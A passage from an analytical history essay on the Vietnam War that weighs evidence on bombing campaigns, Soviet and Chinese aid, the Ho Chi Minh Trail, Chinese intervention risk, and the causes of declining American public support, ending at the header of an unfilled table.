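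Together, these findings are good evidence that American fire near villages often backfired, but they don't cover every kind of strike. Dell and Querubin's results come mostly from 1970 to 1972, after the heaviest ground fighting, and 81 percent of their hamlets were near the thresholds between A and B or between B and C, so they were already fairly secure. The results apply to hamlets that planners bombed because their grade was slightly lower. Planners with good intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever its grade, and the method cannot measure what those strikes achieved. It also does not measure the effect of air attacks on troops in open battle. About a tenth of the missions in the South supported ground operations, but these may have included the most useful ones.

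### The gradual bombing of North Vietnam

Rolling Thunder, the first long bombing campaign against the North, lasted from March 1965 to November 1968. It was meant to put McNamara's gradual pressure on Hanoi and to reduce the flow of troops and supplies to the South. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, thought bombing was worth trying even if it failed, because it would at least answer the charge that the administration had not done all it could.

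At first American aircraft were not allowed to attack north of the 20th parallel, which protected Hanoi and the main port, Haiphong. Johnson later allowed strikes farther north but kept restricted zones around both cities, and he stopped the bombing 16 times, partly in the hope that Hanoi would negotiate. Kort describes how Hanoi used the time to spread out its fuel stores and build one of the strongest air defence systems in the world. In April 1965 the Americans discovered that the North was preparing sites for Soviet anti-aircraft missiles. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, argued that leaving the sites alone would signal to Hanoi not to use them, but Hanoi soon did. The missiles hit relatively few aircraft, but they forced pilots to fly lower, within reach of guns, which accounted for 68 percent of the American aircraft lost in the war.

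By its end, the campaign had destroyed 65 percent of the North's oil storage, 60 percent of its power-generating capacity and some 10,000 trucks, and had knocked out half of the major bridges at one time or another. Yet Hanoi kept sending troops south and did not give up its aims. Both orthodox and revisionist historians regard the campaign as a failure. Orthodox historians usually explain the failure by pointing out that the North had little industry to destroy. Its weapons came from the Soviet Union and China, and guerrillas in the South needed few of them.

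Revisionists reply that a country that imports its weapons is vulnerable if someone closes its ports and railways. About a third of the North's imports came by rail from China, and most of the rest came through Haiphong, which Johnson refused to mine because an attack on Soviet ships might have widened the war. The Joint Chiefs had proposed hitting 94 targets in thirteen weeks. C. Dale Walton, one of the revisionists Kort cites, thinks Johnson restricted "the wrong part of the air war" and should have bombed the South much less and the North almost without limits. The evidence from the villages supports bombing the South less, but the case for bombing the North more depends on what heavier bombing there would have done.

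Bui Tin, a North Vietnamese colonel who later went into exile in France, gave revisionists some support in 1995. He said that concentrated bombing "would have hurt our efforts", while Johnson's slow escalation had given Hanoi time to prepare other routes and facilities. This makes it likely that gradual bombing was a poor way to run the campaign, but he did not say that a heavier attack would have made Hanoi stop.

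### Why bombing worked better in 1972

In 1972 Nixon tried something closer to what the Joint Chiefs had wanted, but against a conventional invasion. On 30 March Hanoi sent regular divisions into the South with tanks and heavy artillery. They attacked across the demilitarised zone between the two countries, in the central highlands, and towards An Loc, north of Saigon. Few American ground combat troops remained. The invaders captured the city of Quang Tri, near the border, but South Vietnamese troops held An Loc and the highland town of Kontum while B-52s bombed the divisions around them. South Vietnam retook Quang Tri in September.

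In May Nixon mined Haiphong harbour and began Linebacker, a new campaign against the North's railways, bridges and fuel supplies. He gave his commanders more freedom than Johnson had allowed. They also had laser-guided bombs, which destroyed bridges that had survived years of ordinary bombing.

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape explains why the two presidents got different results. He distinguishes between punishment, which tries to make a government give in by hurting its people and economy, and denial, which tries to make its military plans fail. He thinks punishment rarely works, because governments will endure great suffering for an important aim. Denial could not achieve much under Johnson, because the communists in the South were fighting mainly as guerrillas, who needed few supplies and could get by on even less by avoiding battle. Pape concludes that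 air power worked better in 1972 because Hanoi was now fighting a conventional war, which required large amounts of fuel and ammunition and forced it to gather its troops where aircraft could find them.

His argument fits the battles in the South best. When Linebacker began on 10 May, An Loc had been under siege for a month, and the last big assault on the town failed within days. The new campaign in the North could hardly have affected that assault so quickly, but bombers could destroy tanks and infantry massed around a town. It is harder to say how much the bombing of the North contributed over the following months, because Hanoi's strategy was not all that had changed since 1968. The Americans had mined the port and had better bombs, and the Viet Cong were much weaker. China and the Soviet Union were improving their relations with Washington, so Nixon ran less risk of a wider war than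 Johnson had.

In October Hanoi dropped its demand that South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, leave office before a ceasefire. Pape treats this as a success for bombing. The invasion's failure on the ground was probably just as important, and so was the American promise to withdraw without requiring North Vietnamese troops to do the same. The concession was also limited, because Hanoi could renew the demand later.

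### Whether the December raids won the war

The October agreement collapsed when Thieu objected and the Americans asked for changes. After talks broke down in December, Nixon sent B-52s against targets around Hanoi and Haiphong from 18 to 29 December, in a campaign called Linebacker II. The Americans lost 15 B-52s, and Hanoi reported about 1,600 civilian deaths. Talks resumed in January, and the two sides signed the Paris accords on the 27th.

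Douglas Pike, an American diplomat and one of the country's leading experts on the Vietnamese communists, shared Thompson's view that these raids had broken Hanoi's will. In 1983 he went further, suggesting in a passage Kort quotes that the same kind of attack in 1965 might have ended the war "within a matter of months, even weeks".

The peace terms are the best argument against Thompson. The January agreement was very similar to the October draft and still left North Vietnamese troops in the South. John Negroponte, one of Kissinger's aides, said the Americans had bombed Hanoi into accepting American concessions. The raids may well have brought Hanoi back to the talks sooner, and they may also have reassured Thieu that Nixon would bomb again if Hanoi broke the agreement. But Hanoi accepted terms close to those it had already approved, and it did not give up the South.

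Another problem with Pike's claim about 1965 is that the United States was then demanding much more. Hanoi would have had to abandon the war in the South while the Viet Cong were winning it and recruiting most of their fighters locally. If bombers had closed Haiphong and wrecked the railways, the guerrillas could have kept fighting for some time with what they had. Hanoi might have sent fewer regular divisions, which would have helped Saigon a great deal. That is a reasonable case for a heavier campaign, but the gain would have fallen well short of victory within weeks.

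Such a campaign would also have carried more risk in 1965. Kort thinks American leaders exaggerated the danger of Chinese intervention, and cites an interview published that February in which Mao said China would fight only if the United States attacked it. Kort may be right that bombing alone would not have brought in the Chinese army. But Johnson had to decide whether to trust Mao's word less than fifteen years after American commanders had misjudged China in Korea.

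### Whether the army ignored counterinsurgency

Krepinevich and Daddis give different reasons why the army kept using firepower in the villages when it did so much harm there. Krepinevich, who thought the army neglected the villages in favor of big battles, blamed habits it had formed while preparing for conventional war. When someone asked Westmoreland how to defeat the insurgency, he answered with one word, "firepower". Daddis, who denies that Westmoreland relied on attrition alone, thinks part of the trouble was that the army could not reliably tell whether pacification was working.

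The Marines, whose village platoons Krepinevich held up as a model, generally used less firepower than the army. They commanded the northernmost of South Vietnam's four military regions until March 1970, while the army commanded the one next to it. Dell and Querubin compared 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary. Hamlets on the Marine side were 56 percentage points less likely to have armed Viet Cong in them and 48 points less likely to suffer a Viet Cong attack, and they had better schools and health care. The Viet Cong's political organisation was about equally active on both sides. In opinion surveys from a wider area, people in the Marine region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans.

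This comparison is much less reliable than the one based on rounding. It depends on a single boundary, which also separated provinces with different Vietnamese officials. Old maps show more roads and military posts in 1929 on what became the Marine side. Marine officers could spend a whole year in combat posts, while army officers usually changed jobs after six months. All of this could have affected security, so the results cannot show how much of the difference came from using less firepower.

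The military historian Austin Long describes a case from 1967, when army troops took over the districts of a Marine division that had moved north to meet an urgent threat. The army fired far more artillery than the Marines had, even on days when it met no enemy, and 88 percent of its rounds were "harassment and interdiction" fire, aimed at areas where the enemy might be. The number of refugees grew five times as fast as before. This strongly supports Krepinevich's account of the army's habits, though the fighting may also have changed that year.

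The same case supports Daddis's point that North Vietnam's regulars limited how many Americans could work in the villages. The Marines had moved that division to the demilitarised zone to face the regulars, where it fought a mostly conventional war.

There is also evidence that the army put real effort into pacification. By 1969 it had officers living in the districts, where they advised local officials and filled in the questionnaires about each hamlet. An army account published in 1974 criticized units in Vietnam for stressing aid to villagers and recommended "brute force" instead. Dell and Querubin quote it as an example of the army's approach, but the criticism implies that other army units were stressing aid.

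Krepinevich is therefore more convincing about how the army used its weapons than about what it neglected. Army commanders knew that control of the villages mattered, and many officers worked on it. But the army also kept firing into and around those villages, and planners used the advisers' questionnaires to help choose which ones to bomb.

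## How much Soviet and Chinese aid and the sanctuaries mattered

The Soviet Union and China armed the communists, including the North Vietnamese regulars who drew the Marines away from the villages. Johnson would not let American troops invade North Vietnam, nor would he send a large ground force into Laos, through which most of the regulars' supplies travelled, so the Americans could attack much of the communists' rear only from the air. These advantages give reason to doubt that the communists were the weaker side. Shao and Zhang, in *Reassessment of Beijing's economic and military aid to Hanoi's War, 1964–75*, quote the historian William Duiker, who found it "difficult to imagine" Hanoi's victory without its allies.

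### What the allies sent

American intelligence agencies valued the arms by estimating what each item would have cost to make in the United States. The aid figures below come from the CIA's *Estimates of Communist Aid to North Vietnam* (1974) for 1965 and 1966, and from the U.S. intelligence community's *Imports of Military Equipment and Materiel by North Vietnam in 1974* (1975) for later years. They leave out training, transport and spare parts. The bomb tonnage comes from *The War in Numbers*.

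| Year | Soviet arms ($ million) | Chinese arms ($ million) | American bombs on North Vietnam (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 310 | 55 | 40,554 |
| 1966 | 500 | 110 | 128,904 |
| 1967 | 675 | 155 | 246,328 |
| 1968 | 415 | 115 | 227,331 |
| 1969 | 175 | 140 | 659 |
| 1970 | 90 | 100 | 2,467 |
| 1971 | 165 | 115 | 2,683 |
| 1972 | 395 | 230 | 215,631 |
| 1973 | 180 | 115 | 15,397 |
| 1974 | 85 | 170 | 0 |

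Soviet deliveries rose and fell with the bombing because they consisted largely of missiles, radars, guns and fighters for defending against it. In 1972, air defence accounted for more than three quarters of Soviet hardware by value, according to *Communist Military and Economic Aid to North Vietnam, 1970-1974* (1975), a joint paper by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. China sent mostly infantry weapons, artillery and ammunition. The Soviet Union supplied about 70 percent of the ten-year total, but Chinese arms probably mattered more to the fighting in the South than their price suggests. In 1965 alone, according to Chinese figures, China sent 220,767 firearms and 1.8 million artillery shells.

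The Soviet Union and China also gave about $2.7 billion in economic aid from 1965 to 1972, three quarters of it Soviet. Much of this was food, fuel and machinery. North Vietnam imported 615,000 tons of food in 1971, which made it easier to move men from farms into the army.

The Soviet Union and China also sent people. A Soviet crew fired the missile that brought down an American F-4 on 24 July 1965, and by May 1966 the Soviet Union had sent 2,266 air defence specialists, according to *Soviet military experts*, an article in the state newspaper Việt Nam News. Between 1965 and 1969, 320,000 Chinese soldiers served in North Vietnam, with 170,000 there at the peak in 1967. They built roads and railways, repaired bomb damage and manned anti-aircraft guns. None of them fought in the South, but they freed Vietnamese to go there. At the peak, they outnumbered the roughly 120,000 fit young men who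 came of age in the North each year.

### How Hanoi drew on both

China and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals throughout the American war, and Hanoi could have lost the support of one of them. Radchenko argues in *The Vietnam War and the Sino-Soviet Split* that the rivalry helped Hanoi because each government wanted to prove that it was the rightful leader of the communist world. Neither could risk appearing to abandon an ally under American bombing.

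Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union until October 1964, wanted better relations with Washington and largely ignored Hanoi's requests. Hanoi moved closer to China, which in 1962 had begun sending enough guns to equip 230 battalions. Khrushchev's successors offered missiles and tanks. In July 1965 Moscow signed an aid agreement, and Beijing granted Hanoi a billion yuan the next day.

The rivalry between China and the Soviet Union also obstructed Soviet aid. China refused to let Soviet aircraft carry arms across its territory and held up trains, so railcars bound for Vietnam piled up at the Sino-Soviet border and the Soviet Union began sending arms by sea. In October 1965 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told North Vietnam's prime minister, Pham Van Dong, that Vietnam would be better off without Soviet aid, but Dong went on to Moscow and asked for more.

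Aid gave neither China nor the Soviet Union much control over Hanoi. China wanted Hanoi to keep fighting and opposed negotiations, but in April 1968 Hanoi agreed to talk to the Americans without consulting Beijing. Over the next two years China withdrew its troops and cut its deliveries of artillery shells from 2.08 million to 397,000 a year. Shao and Zhang interpret the cuts as a sign of displeasure, though Hanoi was also fighting less after Tet and needed fewer shells. The talks continued anyway. Moscow had wanted a settlement for years but had been unable to get one. The CIA's *Patterns and Trends in Soviet Military Aid to North Vietnam* describes Hanoi as a "distant, independent client" and notes that China was eager to criticize the Soviet Union for any weakening of support.

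At Geneva in 1954, the Soviet Union and China both wanted a settlement and pressed the Viet Minh to accept less than they held. The Sino-Soviet split made such joint pressure much harder. The split helped Hanoi even when China turned towards the United States. In 1971 Beijing promised more aid to show that Nixon's coming visit was not a betrayal, and between 1971 and 1973 it delivered 420 tanks and 13,979 trucks, taking some equipment from its own army.

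### How the Ho Chi Minh Trail worked

In May 1959 the party set up a unit called Group 559 to move men and arms south. Its first porters each carried four rifles or a 44-pound box of ammunition, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* (2005). The route initially crossed the demilitarized zone. In 1961 the North Vietnamese began shifting it to the Laotian side of the mountains, and in 1964 they began rebuilding it for trucks. The CIA's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* (1971) reported that the road network in southern Laos grew from 340 miles in 1965 to more than 1,900 miles by March 1971, in a corridor just over 300 miles long.

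Supplies entered Laos through three mountain passes and came together around Tchepone, a town about 25 miles from the South Vietnamese border post of Khe Sanh. From there they continued south, and side roads led east into South Vietnam or on into Cambodia. Between 40,000 and 50,000 people ran the system. They belonged to about 16 regional commands called *binh tram*, or "military stations", each with its own drivers, engineers and anti-aircraft gunners.

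Each driver covered only one stretch of the route. At nightfall a convoy of 5 to 15 trucks loaded at a hidden store and drove at 10 to 15 miles an hour to another, usually in the next command's area. The men unloaded and hid the trucks before dawn, and normally drove back empty the following night. Since they always drove the same stretch, they needed little or no light. Where trucks could not pass, bicycles, porters and boats could take over. From 1968 engineers also laid fuel pipelines into Laos, and the CIA's *The North Vietnamese Logistical System* (1970) estimated that the first pipeline could carry about a thousand tons a day.

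The traffic depended on the weather. When the rains ended in October, engineers spent about a month repairing the roads. The commands then refilled their own stores, and in January they began what they called the "general offensive", pushing supplies south as fast as they could until the rains returned in May.

The forces in the South needed little from outside, partly because they got much of their food locally. Weapons and Warfare cites a CIA estimate that 50,000 tons of ammunition came down the Ho Chi Minh Trail from 1966 to 1971, or about 23 tons a day. Fandom, a weak source, puts all supplies except food at about 15 tons a day in quiet periods and 120 in 1968, but its lower figure is close to the CIA's.

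A rough calculation shows how the trucks could manage this. HistoryNet gives an estimate of 500 to 1,000 trucks moving each night in 1970–71, each with room for about four tons. If half were returning empty and the rest were spread evenly over 16 stages, the trucks on each stage could carry 60 to 125 tons south each night. Some of that had to feed the Trail's workers and the soldiers marching past, but the remainder still allowed for losses.

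### Why the bombing did not close it

American aircraft dropped 433,365 tons of bombs on southern Laos in 1969, more than three times the 1967 figure, and about 400,000 tons in each of the next two years. From 1966 to 1971 they dropped 1.6 million tons there, about 32 times the tonnage of ammunition in the CIA's estimate.

The bombers did a lot of damage, but mostly to things Hanoi could replace or go around. B-52s stripped the passes of trees and covered them with craters, but few bombs hit the narrow roads, and the churned soil made it easier for engineers to dig bypasses. In the north of the road system, one blocked road might have four alternatives. Crews cleared minefields by throwing in rocks tied to cords and dragging them back to set off the mines.

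Trucks were also hard to find at night. The Americans scattered some 20,000 sound and vibration sensors along the Trail, and analysts and computers in Thailand used the signals to predict where convoys would be. At the peak of the 1971–72 campaign, crews of AC-130 gunships, slow aircraft with heavy guns and night sensors, reported hitting an average of 8.3 trucks per mission. Fighter crews flew far more missions but reported an average of 0.3.

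Even those reports were probably too high. The air force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 20,000 trucks in the 1970–71 dry season, when the CIA thought about 2,500 were working in southern Laos. Real losses could still have been in the thousands, since North Vietnam's allies kept sending replacements. China delivered an average of more than 4,600 trucks a year from 1971 to 1973.

General William Momyer, who commanded the American air force in Vietnam from 1966 to 1968, answered critics by saying he had not expected bombing to stop the supply traffic, only to reduce it until the enemy could not sustain operations. The bombing probably did lengthen the time Hanoi needed to prepare an offensive, and it occupied thousands of workers and gunners. But Momyer's standard suits an enemy who has to fight every day, and Hanoi could build up its stores for a season or longer and attack when it was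 ready.

Bombing the North had a similar effect. Hanoi put some 600,000 people to work, full or part time, repairing and building roads and railways. The CIA described the cost as a heavy "tax" on the war, but noted that Moscow and Beijing paid much of it. The United States was trying to exhaust Hanoi by destroying trucks and fuel that other governments had bought. The soldiers still had to come from North Vietnam, but bombing could not stop them from walking south. The CIA estimated that 630,000 made the journey between 1966 and 1971.

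### The back door through Cambodia

From 1966 Hanoi had a second supply route, through neutral Cambodia. At China's request, the country's ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, let ships unload arms at the port of Sihanoukville, and trucks took them to bases near the South Vietnamese border. American aircraft did not bomb this route until March 1969, when they began secret raids on the bases.

American officials argued for years about how much came this way. The military headquarters in South Vietnam estimated 17,800 tons of arms and ammunition between October 1966 and September 1969. The CIA could confirm only 7,100 tons, plus 4,100 tons of other military cargo, and thought the Trail was the main route even for the southern half of the country. By March 1971 the CIA had raised its figure to 21,600 tons, an average of about 20 tons a day, so the military's estimate had been much closer to the truth.

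Hanoi lost the use of the Cambodian port when Cambodian politicians overthrew Sihanouk in March 1970. In May and June, American and South Vietnamese troops invaded the border bases, and the Pentagon claimed they had destroyed enough weapons for 74 battalions and set Hanoi back 15 months. The claim is plausible, since Hanoi's next major offensive came 21 months after the invasion ended. But that offensive was larger and better equipped than Tet, and Hanoi supplied it without the port. Losing one sanctuary delayed the communists but did not cripple them, because they could bring more supplies through Laos.

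### Whether an army could have cut the Trail

Westmoreland proposed using ground troops to block the roads, which aircraft could not do, and estimated that he would need three American divisions. Johnson refused, partly because of the number of troops and partly because he had promised not to widen the war. Summers later defended the same basic plan. It looks attractive on a map because Tchepone was close to the border and the roads from all three passes ran towards it. Infantry could also hold a road in darkness and rain, when pilots could barely see it.

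But holding one town would not have been enough. In 1966 McNamara approved a barrier of mines, sensors and strongpoints that was to run about 160 miles from the coast across Laos to the Mekong River. Three divisions could not have manned the Laotian part continuously, so they would have had to patrol it from a few bases, with their own supplies coming over the mountains and North Vietnam's regular army close by. Hanoi had already moved the Trail west once and would have tried to do so again. Until 1970 it could also have sent more supplies through Sihanoukville.

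The block would have been easiest to set up in 1965, when the road network was small, but it would also have done the least then because most of the guerrillas were southerners who needed few supplies. By 1972 Hanoi depended on tanks, heavy guns and fuel, so a block could have been devastating, but the Trail had far more roads and defenders. An early block might have prevented the 1972 invasion if it had held until then, but the Americans would have had to keep three divisions in Laos for seven years.

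The only real attempt came in 1971, after Congress had barred American ground troops from Laos. On 8 February South Vietnamese forces crossed the border in Operation Lam Son 719, with American air support. The Los Angeles Times (1994) puts the force at 17,000 men. They stopped about ten miles in and did not advance again until 3 March. They reached Tchepone but left after two days under counterattack. By 24 March they were out of Laos, having abandoned large numbers of tanks and trucks.

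Hanoi had expected the attack. The commands on the Trail rushed supplies out of the Tchepone area to safer stores farther south, while also supplying the troops fighting the invasion. This shows how hard it was to cut off supplies with a short raid, but the attack is a poor test of Westmoreland's plan. The South Vietnamese force was much smaller than three American divisions, had no American infantry or advisers with it on the ground, and attacked a Trail that Hanoi had spent six years enlarging.

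### Whether China would have fought

The chief objection to a wider ground war was that China might enter it, as it had in Korea. Mao made conflicting statements about whether he would send troops. In June 1964 he promised North Vietnamese generals that Chinese "volunteers" would cross the border if the Americans attacked the North. In August he criticised his general staff for being too eager to send troops. The following January he told the American journalist Edgar Snow that his earlier statements about sending troops had been "empty talk". A few months later, after the Americans had begun bombing the North and landing troops in the South, he ordered China to prepare for war and sent the first of the 320,000 men.

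Mao seems to have been in no hurry to rescue Hanoi. In October 1964 he advised Pham Van Dong to let invading American troops move inland and to keep North Vietnam's main forces away from them. Radchenko finds that Beijing signalled to Washington through several channels that it would stay out of the war unless the Americans attacked China directly.

According to research published by Chinese scholars since the 1990s and summarised by HistoryNet, China would have sent more aid but left the fighting to Hanoi if the Americans had invaded only the southern part of North Vietnam. Mao was prepared to send combat units if American forces moved into the north of the country or bombed southern China. He might have changed his mind, but an advance on Hanoi would also have met Chinese soldiers already in the country. Le Duan had requested them to help defend the area between the capital and the Chinese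 border.

Johnson therefore had good reason to fear that invading the northern heartland would bring China into the war. The risk was probably much smaller for a force that stayed in southern Laos, which would have crossed neither of Mao's apparent limits, but Johnson could not know where those limits were. China did not intervene when American troops entered Cambodia in 1970 or when South Vietnamese troops entered Laos in 1971. By then, however, Chinese and Soviet troops had clashed on their border and Mao wanted better relations with Washington, so those cases are weak evidence of what he would have done in 1966.

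### Whether aid decided the outcome

Aid alone could not win the war, because Saigon had a richer backer and lost. American military aid to South Vietnam was about $700 million in the last year of the war, while the CIA and DIA estimated military aid to Hanoi in 1974 at about $400 million. The agencies warned against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison. South Vietnam's forces were about twice as large as the North Vietnamese forces in the South because they had to protect people and territory everywhere, and they relied on expensive aircraft to reach wherever the communists attacked. More than half of the American money went to support such as transport, maintenance and contractors, compared with about 30 percent on the communist side.

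Hanoi's military strength depended on how quickly it used up its supplies as well as on how much aid its allies sent. Military aid fell by almost half between 1972 and 1974, yet by mid-1974 Hanoi had its most powerful force ever in the South. Fighting had declined after the ceasefire, so Hanoi could keep more of what it received.

It is much harder to imagine Hanoi winning with no aid at all. The guerrillas could have fought on for years with captured weapons and a little ammunition, as they had in places like Long An before 1965. But it was North Vietnam's regular army that ended the war, and the country could not make the tanks, heavy artillery, missiles or fuel that army used. The army also needed more ammunition as the war became more conventional. In 1974 American analysts detected about 40,000 tons of ammunition moving south, or 110 tons a day, nearly five times the earlier average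 on the Trail.

The sanctuaries made this aid more effective. Hanoi had to defend the North against aircraft, largely with Soviet equipment, but it never had to keep most of its army at home to meet an invasion, while Saigon had to guard its whole country at once. In 1972 Hanoi could send 14 divisions and 26 independent regiments into the South, according to Shao and Zhang.

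## What turned the American public against the war

By the time Hanoi sent those divisions south in 1972, most American troops had gone home and most Americans thought the war had been a mistake. Between August 1965 and May 1971, Gallup asked 23 times whether the United States had been wrong to send troops to fight in Vietnam. Researchers usually count the answer "no" as support for the war. Lorell and Kelley's RAND report *Casualties, Public Opinion, and Presidential Policy During the Vietnam War* (1985) puts support at 61 percent in August 1965, 48 percent in July 1967, 41 percent in March 1968 and 28 percent in May 1971. Support fell 13 points well before the Tet Offensive, 7 points in the months around it, and 13 more over the next three years.

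Until the end of 1967, most Americans who disliked Johnson's policy wanted to escalate drastically and finish the war quickly, so people who called the war a mistake did not necessarily want to leave. The opposition moved towards withdrawal only later. Scholars and soldiers have blamed the loss of support on American casualties, press coverage of Tet, and a growing belief that the war could not be won.

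### American casualties

Before he looked for Hanoi's breaking point, Mueller studied how Americans reacted to their own losses. In a 1971 article that Janda, in *Mueller*, reprints in part, he compared polls from Korea and Vietnam with the number of American casualties at the time of each poll, counting the wounded and missing as well as the dead. He used the logarithm of that number, so a rise from 1,000 to 10,000 counts as much as one from 10,000 to 100,000. For Vietnam he found:

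**support (%) = 121.68 − 15.76 × log₁₀(casualties)**

The logarithm of 10,000 is 4, so at 10,000 casualties the equation gives 121.68 − 63.04, or about 59 percent support. At 100,000 casualties it gives about 43 percent. Each tenfold increase lowers support by almost 16 points, compared with almost 15 in Korea. Early losses reduce support much more than late ones. An increase from 10,000 casualties to 20,000 lowers it by nearly 5 points, but an increase from 100,000 to 110,000 lowers it by less than one. Mueller thought people with serious doubts gave up on a war early, leaving supporters who were much harder to lose.

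Support fell quickly in Korea and slowly in Vietnam, and the equation explains the difference by how quickly casualties mounted. This difference is better evidence for the role of casualties than the close fit in either war alone because, as Mueller pointed out, anything that rose steadily during a war would match falling support reasonably well.

The running total also hides sudden losses. In February 1968, 2,124 Americans died in combat, but the total was already so large that Mueller's equation implies a drop in support of less than one point, if the number of wounded grew at the same rate. Gartner and Segura reanalysed his polls in *War, casualties, and public opinion* and found that recent losses also mattered when casualties were accelerating. Lorell and Kelley describe a similar study of Johnson's popularity by Samuel Kernell, which found that 478 American deaths in a month were associated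 with a fall of about a point and a half. Other research by Gartner and his colleagues found that support fell further in places that had lost more men.

Lorell and Kelley also obtained unpublished answers to Harris polls that asked people to say in their own words what troubled them most about the war. In July 1967, 31 percent of the answers were about casualties or killing, and 12 percent were about lack of progress, the next most common complaint. By March 1968 the share about casualties had risen to 44 percent. Few people were thinking of someone they knew, since even among those who felt the war had affected them personally, only 9 percent had lost a husband or son or knew anyone who had died.

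These answers are good evidence that casualties upset people, but people can hate the losses and still think a war is worth winning. *John Mueller's "War, Presidents and Public Opinion"* (Miller 2007), a critical blog post, cites a Gallup poll from early 1944 in which only 14 percent of Americans expected to regard entering the Second World War as a mistake, although far more of their soldiers were dying than in Korea or Vietnam. Support for the Iraq war, by contrast, fell much faster for each casualty than support for Vietnam had. Mueller's equation therefore describes the limited wars in Korea and Vietnam well, but the number of casualties a public will accept depends on what it thinks the war is for.

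Miller also objects that military planners have used the casualty explanation to justify relying on aircraft and artillery, regardless of the effect on foreign civilians. Lorell and Kelley, writing for an air force project on weapons that would expose fewer Americans to combat, recommended designing forces to keep American casualties low.

### The Tet Offensive

Hanoi planned the attacks of early 1968 to bring down the government in Saigon, and their effect on American voters was largely a by-product. Moïse describes in *The myths of the Tet Offensive* how North Vietnamese troops began shelling Khe Sanh on the night of 20–21 January to draw the Americans' attention to the remote northwest. Other units were then all supposed to strike by surprise before dawn on 31 January. In most areas, they were to slip past the main American forces and attack towns and cities that the South Vietnamese army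 guarded.

The coordination failed badly. Communist units attacked Da Nang, Nha Trang and several other towns a day early, which warned the defenders elsewhere. Other attacks came a day or more late. Only the smaller of the two units assigned to attack the American embassy in Saigon arrived.

The South Vietnamese army did not collapse, but the communists' southern headquarters believed it was about to, and on 21 February ordered their forces to keep up the pressure. Moïse thinks this decision turned a defeat into a disaster. It also prolonged the fighting, which many histories treat as nearly over by the end of February. Very heavy combat lasted 21 weeks, until 22 June, and killed about 8,500 Americans, at more than twice the 1967 rate. May was the Americans' worst month of the war, with 2,169 killed in combat.

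South Vietnam lost more men than the United States did. Its combat deaths rose from 12,716 in 1967 to 27,915 in 1968. The American command estimated that 45,000 people on the communist side had died by the end of February, including 5,000 civilians and 5,000 political workers. If the other 35,000 were soldiers, as the command's intelligence chief later claimed, about 14 percent of communist troops in the South had died in a month.

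Moïse considers it a serious exaggeration to say, as many American officers have written, that Tet destroyed the Viet Cong. By American estimates, southerners still made up more than half of the communist forces in October 1968, and the Viet Cong's political organisation shrank only from 84,700 people in January to 81,700 in September. Those estimates include new recruits, so they do not show how many experienced members had survived. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the Americans had won a quick and easy victory that the press failed to recognise.

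### Whether journalists turned a victory into a defeat

Peter Braestrup, who had reported from Saigon for the Washington Post, made the best-known case against the press in *Big Story* (1977). He concluded that journalists portrayed Tet as a disaster for the United States and South Vietnam, and did little to correct that impression when the situation improved. Others have gone further and accused the press of reporting a communist military victory.

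Moïse tested this claim against the quotations in Braestrup's book. On 14 February Walter Cronkite, the anchorman of CBS News and probably the most influential journalist in the country, said that the Viet Cong had "suffered a military defeat". NBC and *Time* magazine made similar judgements. Several journalists thought the communists had won a psychological or political victory, which was largely true. Cronkite was gloomy about the war in his famous broadcast of 27 February, but he said of the offensive itself, "The referees of history may make it a draw."

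American commanders were more alarmed in private. On 12 February Westmoreland cabled Washington that he "desperately" needed reinforcements to be sure of holding the two northernmost provinces. His chief of staff set up a small team to consider using nuclear weapons if another attack led to a catastrophe. Moïse relies heavily on passages that Braestrup selected, but Braestrup had a strong reason to include the most damaging ones.

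The shock came partly from officials' earlier optimism. In November 1967 Westmoreland told the National Press Club that "the enemy's hopes are bankrupt", and his headquarters called its review of 1967 "A Year of Progress". Moïse argues that even after their losses, the communists had more troops in the South at the end of February than the U.S. military had estimated in January. Accurate reporting of the fighting was therefore enough to discredit the official account.

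Television's effect is harder to judge from quotations, because pictures may affect people more than an anchorman's verdict. Daniel Hallin's *The "Uncensored War"* (1986) found that network evening news mostly favoured the war before Tet and became more critical afterwards, as politicians and officials began to disagree openly. Althaus and his colleagues (2014) compared five wars and found that news reports tended to play down the human toll, and that this had changed little in a century. But in the March 1968 Harris poll, some people said television had made them more opposed to the war, and almost half of the reasons they gave mentioned casualties, bloodshed or the horror of war.

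The timing also counts against blaming the coverage of Tet. Support for the war fell 20 points in Gallup's polls between August 1965 and March 1968, and 13 of those points had gone by July 1967, when television coverage was still mostly favourable.

Sidman and Norpoth (2012), in *Fighting to win*, see much less change before Tet. They filled some of the gaps in the Gallup series with other polls and found 47 percent support in both November 1964 and November 1967. Their comparison is less useful for measuring the decline before Tet because it begins before American combat troops landed. Support rose as Johnson sent them, then fell from that higher level. The November 1964 figure also seems to come from a differently worded question.

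Tet still did lasting damage to public support for the war. Sidman and Norpoth estimate that it lowered support by 2.85 points at first and that each further monthly drop was 80 percent of the one before, which adds up to about 14 points (2.85 ÷ (1 − 0.8)). When they accounted for Tet this way, the estimated effect of casualties shrank by almost two thirds. But thousands of Americans died in the offensive and the months after it, so their method cannot cleanly separate the shock of Tet from the losses it caused.

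### Whether people stopped expecting to win

Sidman and Norpoth think Tet mattered because it destroyed the belief that the United States was winning. They draw on Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler, who argued about the Iraq war that people will tolerate casualties as long as they expect success. On this view, the losses of the Second World War did little harm to morale because Americans were confident of victory.

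In late February 1968, Gallup asked Americans both about progress in Vietnam and whether the war was a mistake. About seven in ten of those who thought the United States and its allies were making progress supported the war, compared with only two in ten of those who thought they were losing ground. In November 1967 most Americans had seen progress, but by June 1968 more of them thought their side was losing ground.

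The two answers are strongly linked, but the link does not show which came first. Adam Berinsky and James Druckman object that people may say a war is going badly because they already dislike it. Someone who turned against the war in 1966 because of the draft or the bombing would probably also have told Gallup in 1968 that it was failing.

Another possibility is that people took both opinions from political leaders. The political scientist John Zaller argues that the public changed its mind on Vietnam because the country's elite no longer agreed about the war. Sidman and Norpoth found that Democrats and Republicans with the same view of the war's progress hardly differed in their support for it. This is weak evidence against Zaller, because the Democrats were divided by 1968 and their voters had no single party position to follow.

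*The War in Numbers* shows that American losses fell sharply after 1968 while the war went on, so those years offer a further test.

| Year | Men drafted | American troops in Vietnam at year's end | American combat deaths | South Vietnamese combat deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
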